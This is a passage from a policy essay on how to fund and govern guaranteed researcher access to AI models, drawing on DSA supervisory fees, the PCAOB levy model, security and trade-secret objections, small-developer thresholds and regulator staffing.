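The EU already charges a supervisory fee under the DSA, but the money funds the Commission's oversight, not outside researchers. The fee shows two ways a levy can go wrong. The Act caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing, and OpenAI might owe nothing for ChatGPT. In September 2025, an EU court annulled the fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong type of legal act.

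A levy on revenue would avoid the first problem but would shrink in a crash. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees financial auditors in the US, instead sets a budget and divides most of the cost among listed companies according to their market value. If one company fails, the others make up the difference. Politicians can still end such an arrangement. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to move the board's work into another agency, though the plan didn't survive in the Senate.

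### Objections to guaranteed access

AI companies have good reason to worry about security. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with a less protected model could misuse it, or leak details of the safeguards to someone who would. They suggest temporary accounts, records of everything an evaluator does, and supervised rooms for the most sensitive work. Banks and drug companies already give outsiders access under similar controls.

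These precautions make sense for unfiltered models and weights but are harder to justify for a product that anyone with a credit card can use. Bruns notes that social media platforms argued researchers couldn't be trusted with sensitive data while selling the same kinds of data to paying customers. One researcher who applied to LinkedIn for public data faced about 40 questions and thought almost no organisation could meet the security requirements.

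Companies also fear losing trade secrets. Under the DSA, if a request for non-public data would expose confidential information, a platform can ask the regulator to change the request, but it must suggest another way to meet the researcher's need. Legislators could include the same rule in AI laws. Companies could still object, but they could no longer end a study simply by calling something a secret. But a regulator without technical staff might struggle to tell a real secret from an excuse.

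Brundage and colleagues warn that some start-ups might not launch a product if they had to pay for even a basic audit. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California does by applying its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a company with little revenue may still build a dangerous model. A better threshold might combine revenue with the model's abilities, and a levy could pay for audits of small developers whose models crossed it. Developers that publish their models' weights already give researchers much of the access they need, and the EU code accepts publishing weights as one way to provide access.

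Regulators may not have enough staff to run these access schemes. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest such bodies, had just over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart had far less. Under the DSA, Ireland's coordinator handles applications for most of the platforms, and a similar bottleneck could form wherever AI companies are concentrated.

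Regulators could save time by approving a research group once for several years instead of checking every project. This would also address a common complaint about the social media programmes, that project-by-project checks burden laboratories running many studies at once. Automatic approval after a deadline would put pressure on a slow regulator, but it would be too risky for unfiltered models. It would suit ordinary API access, where a mistaken approval gives applicants little they couldn't already buy.
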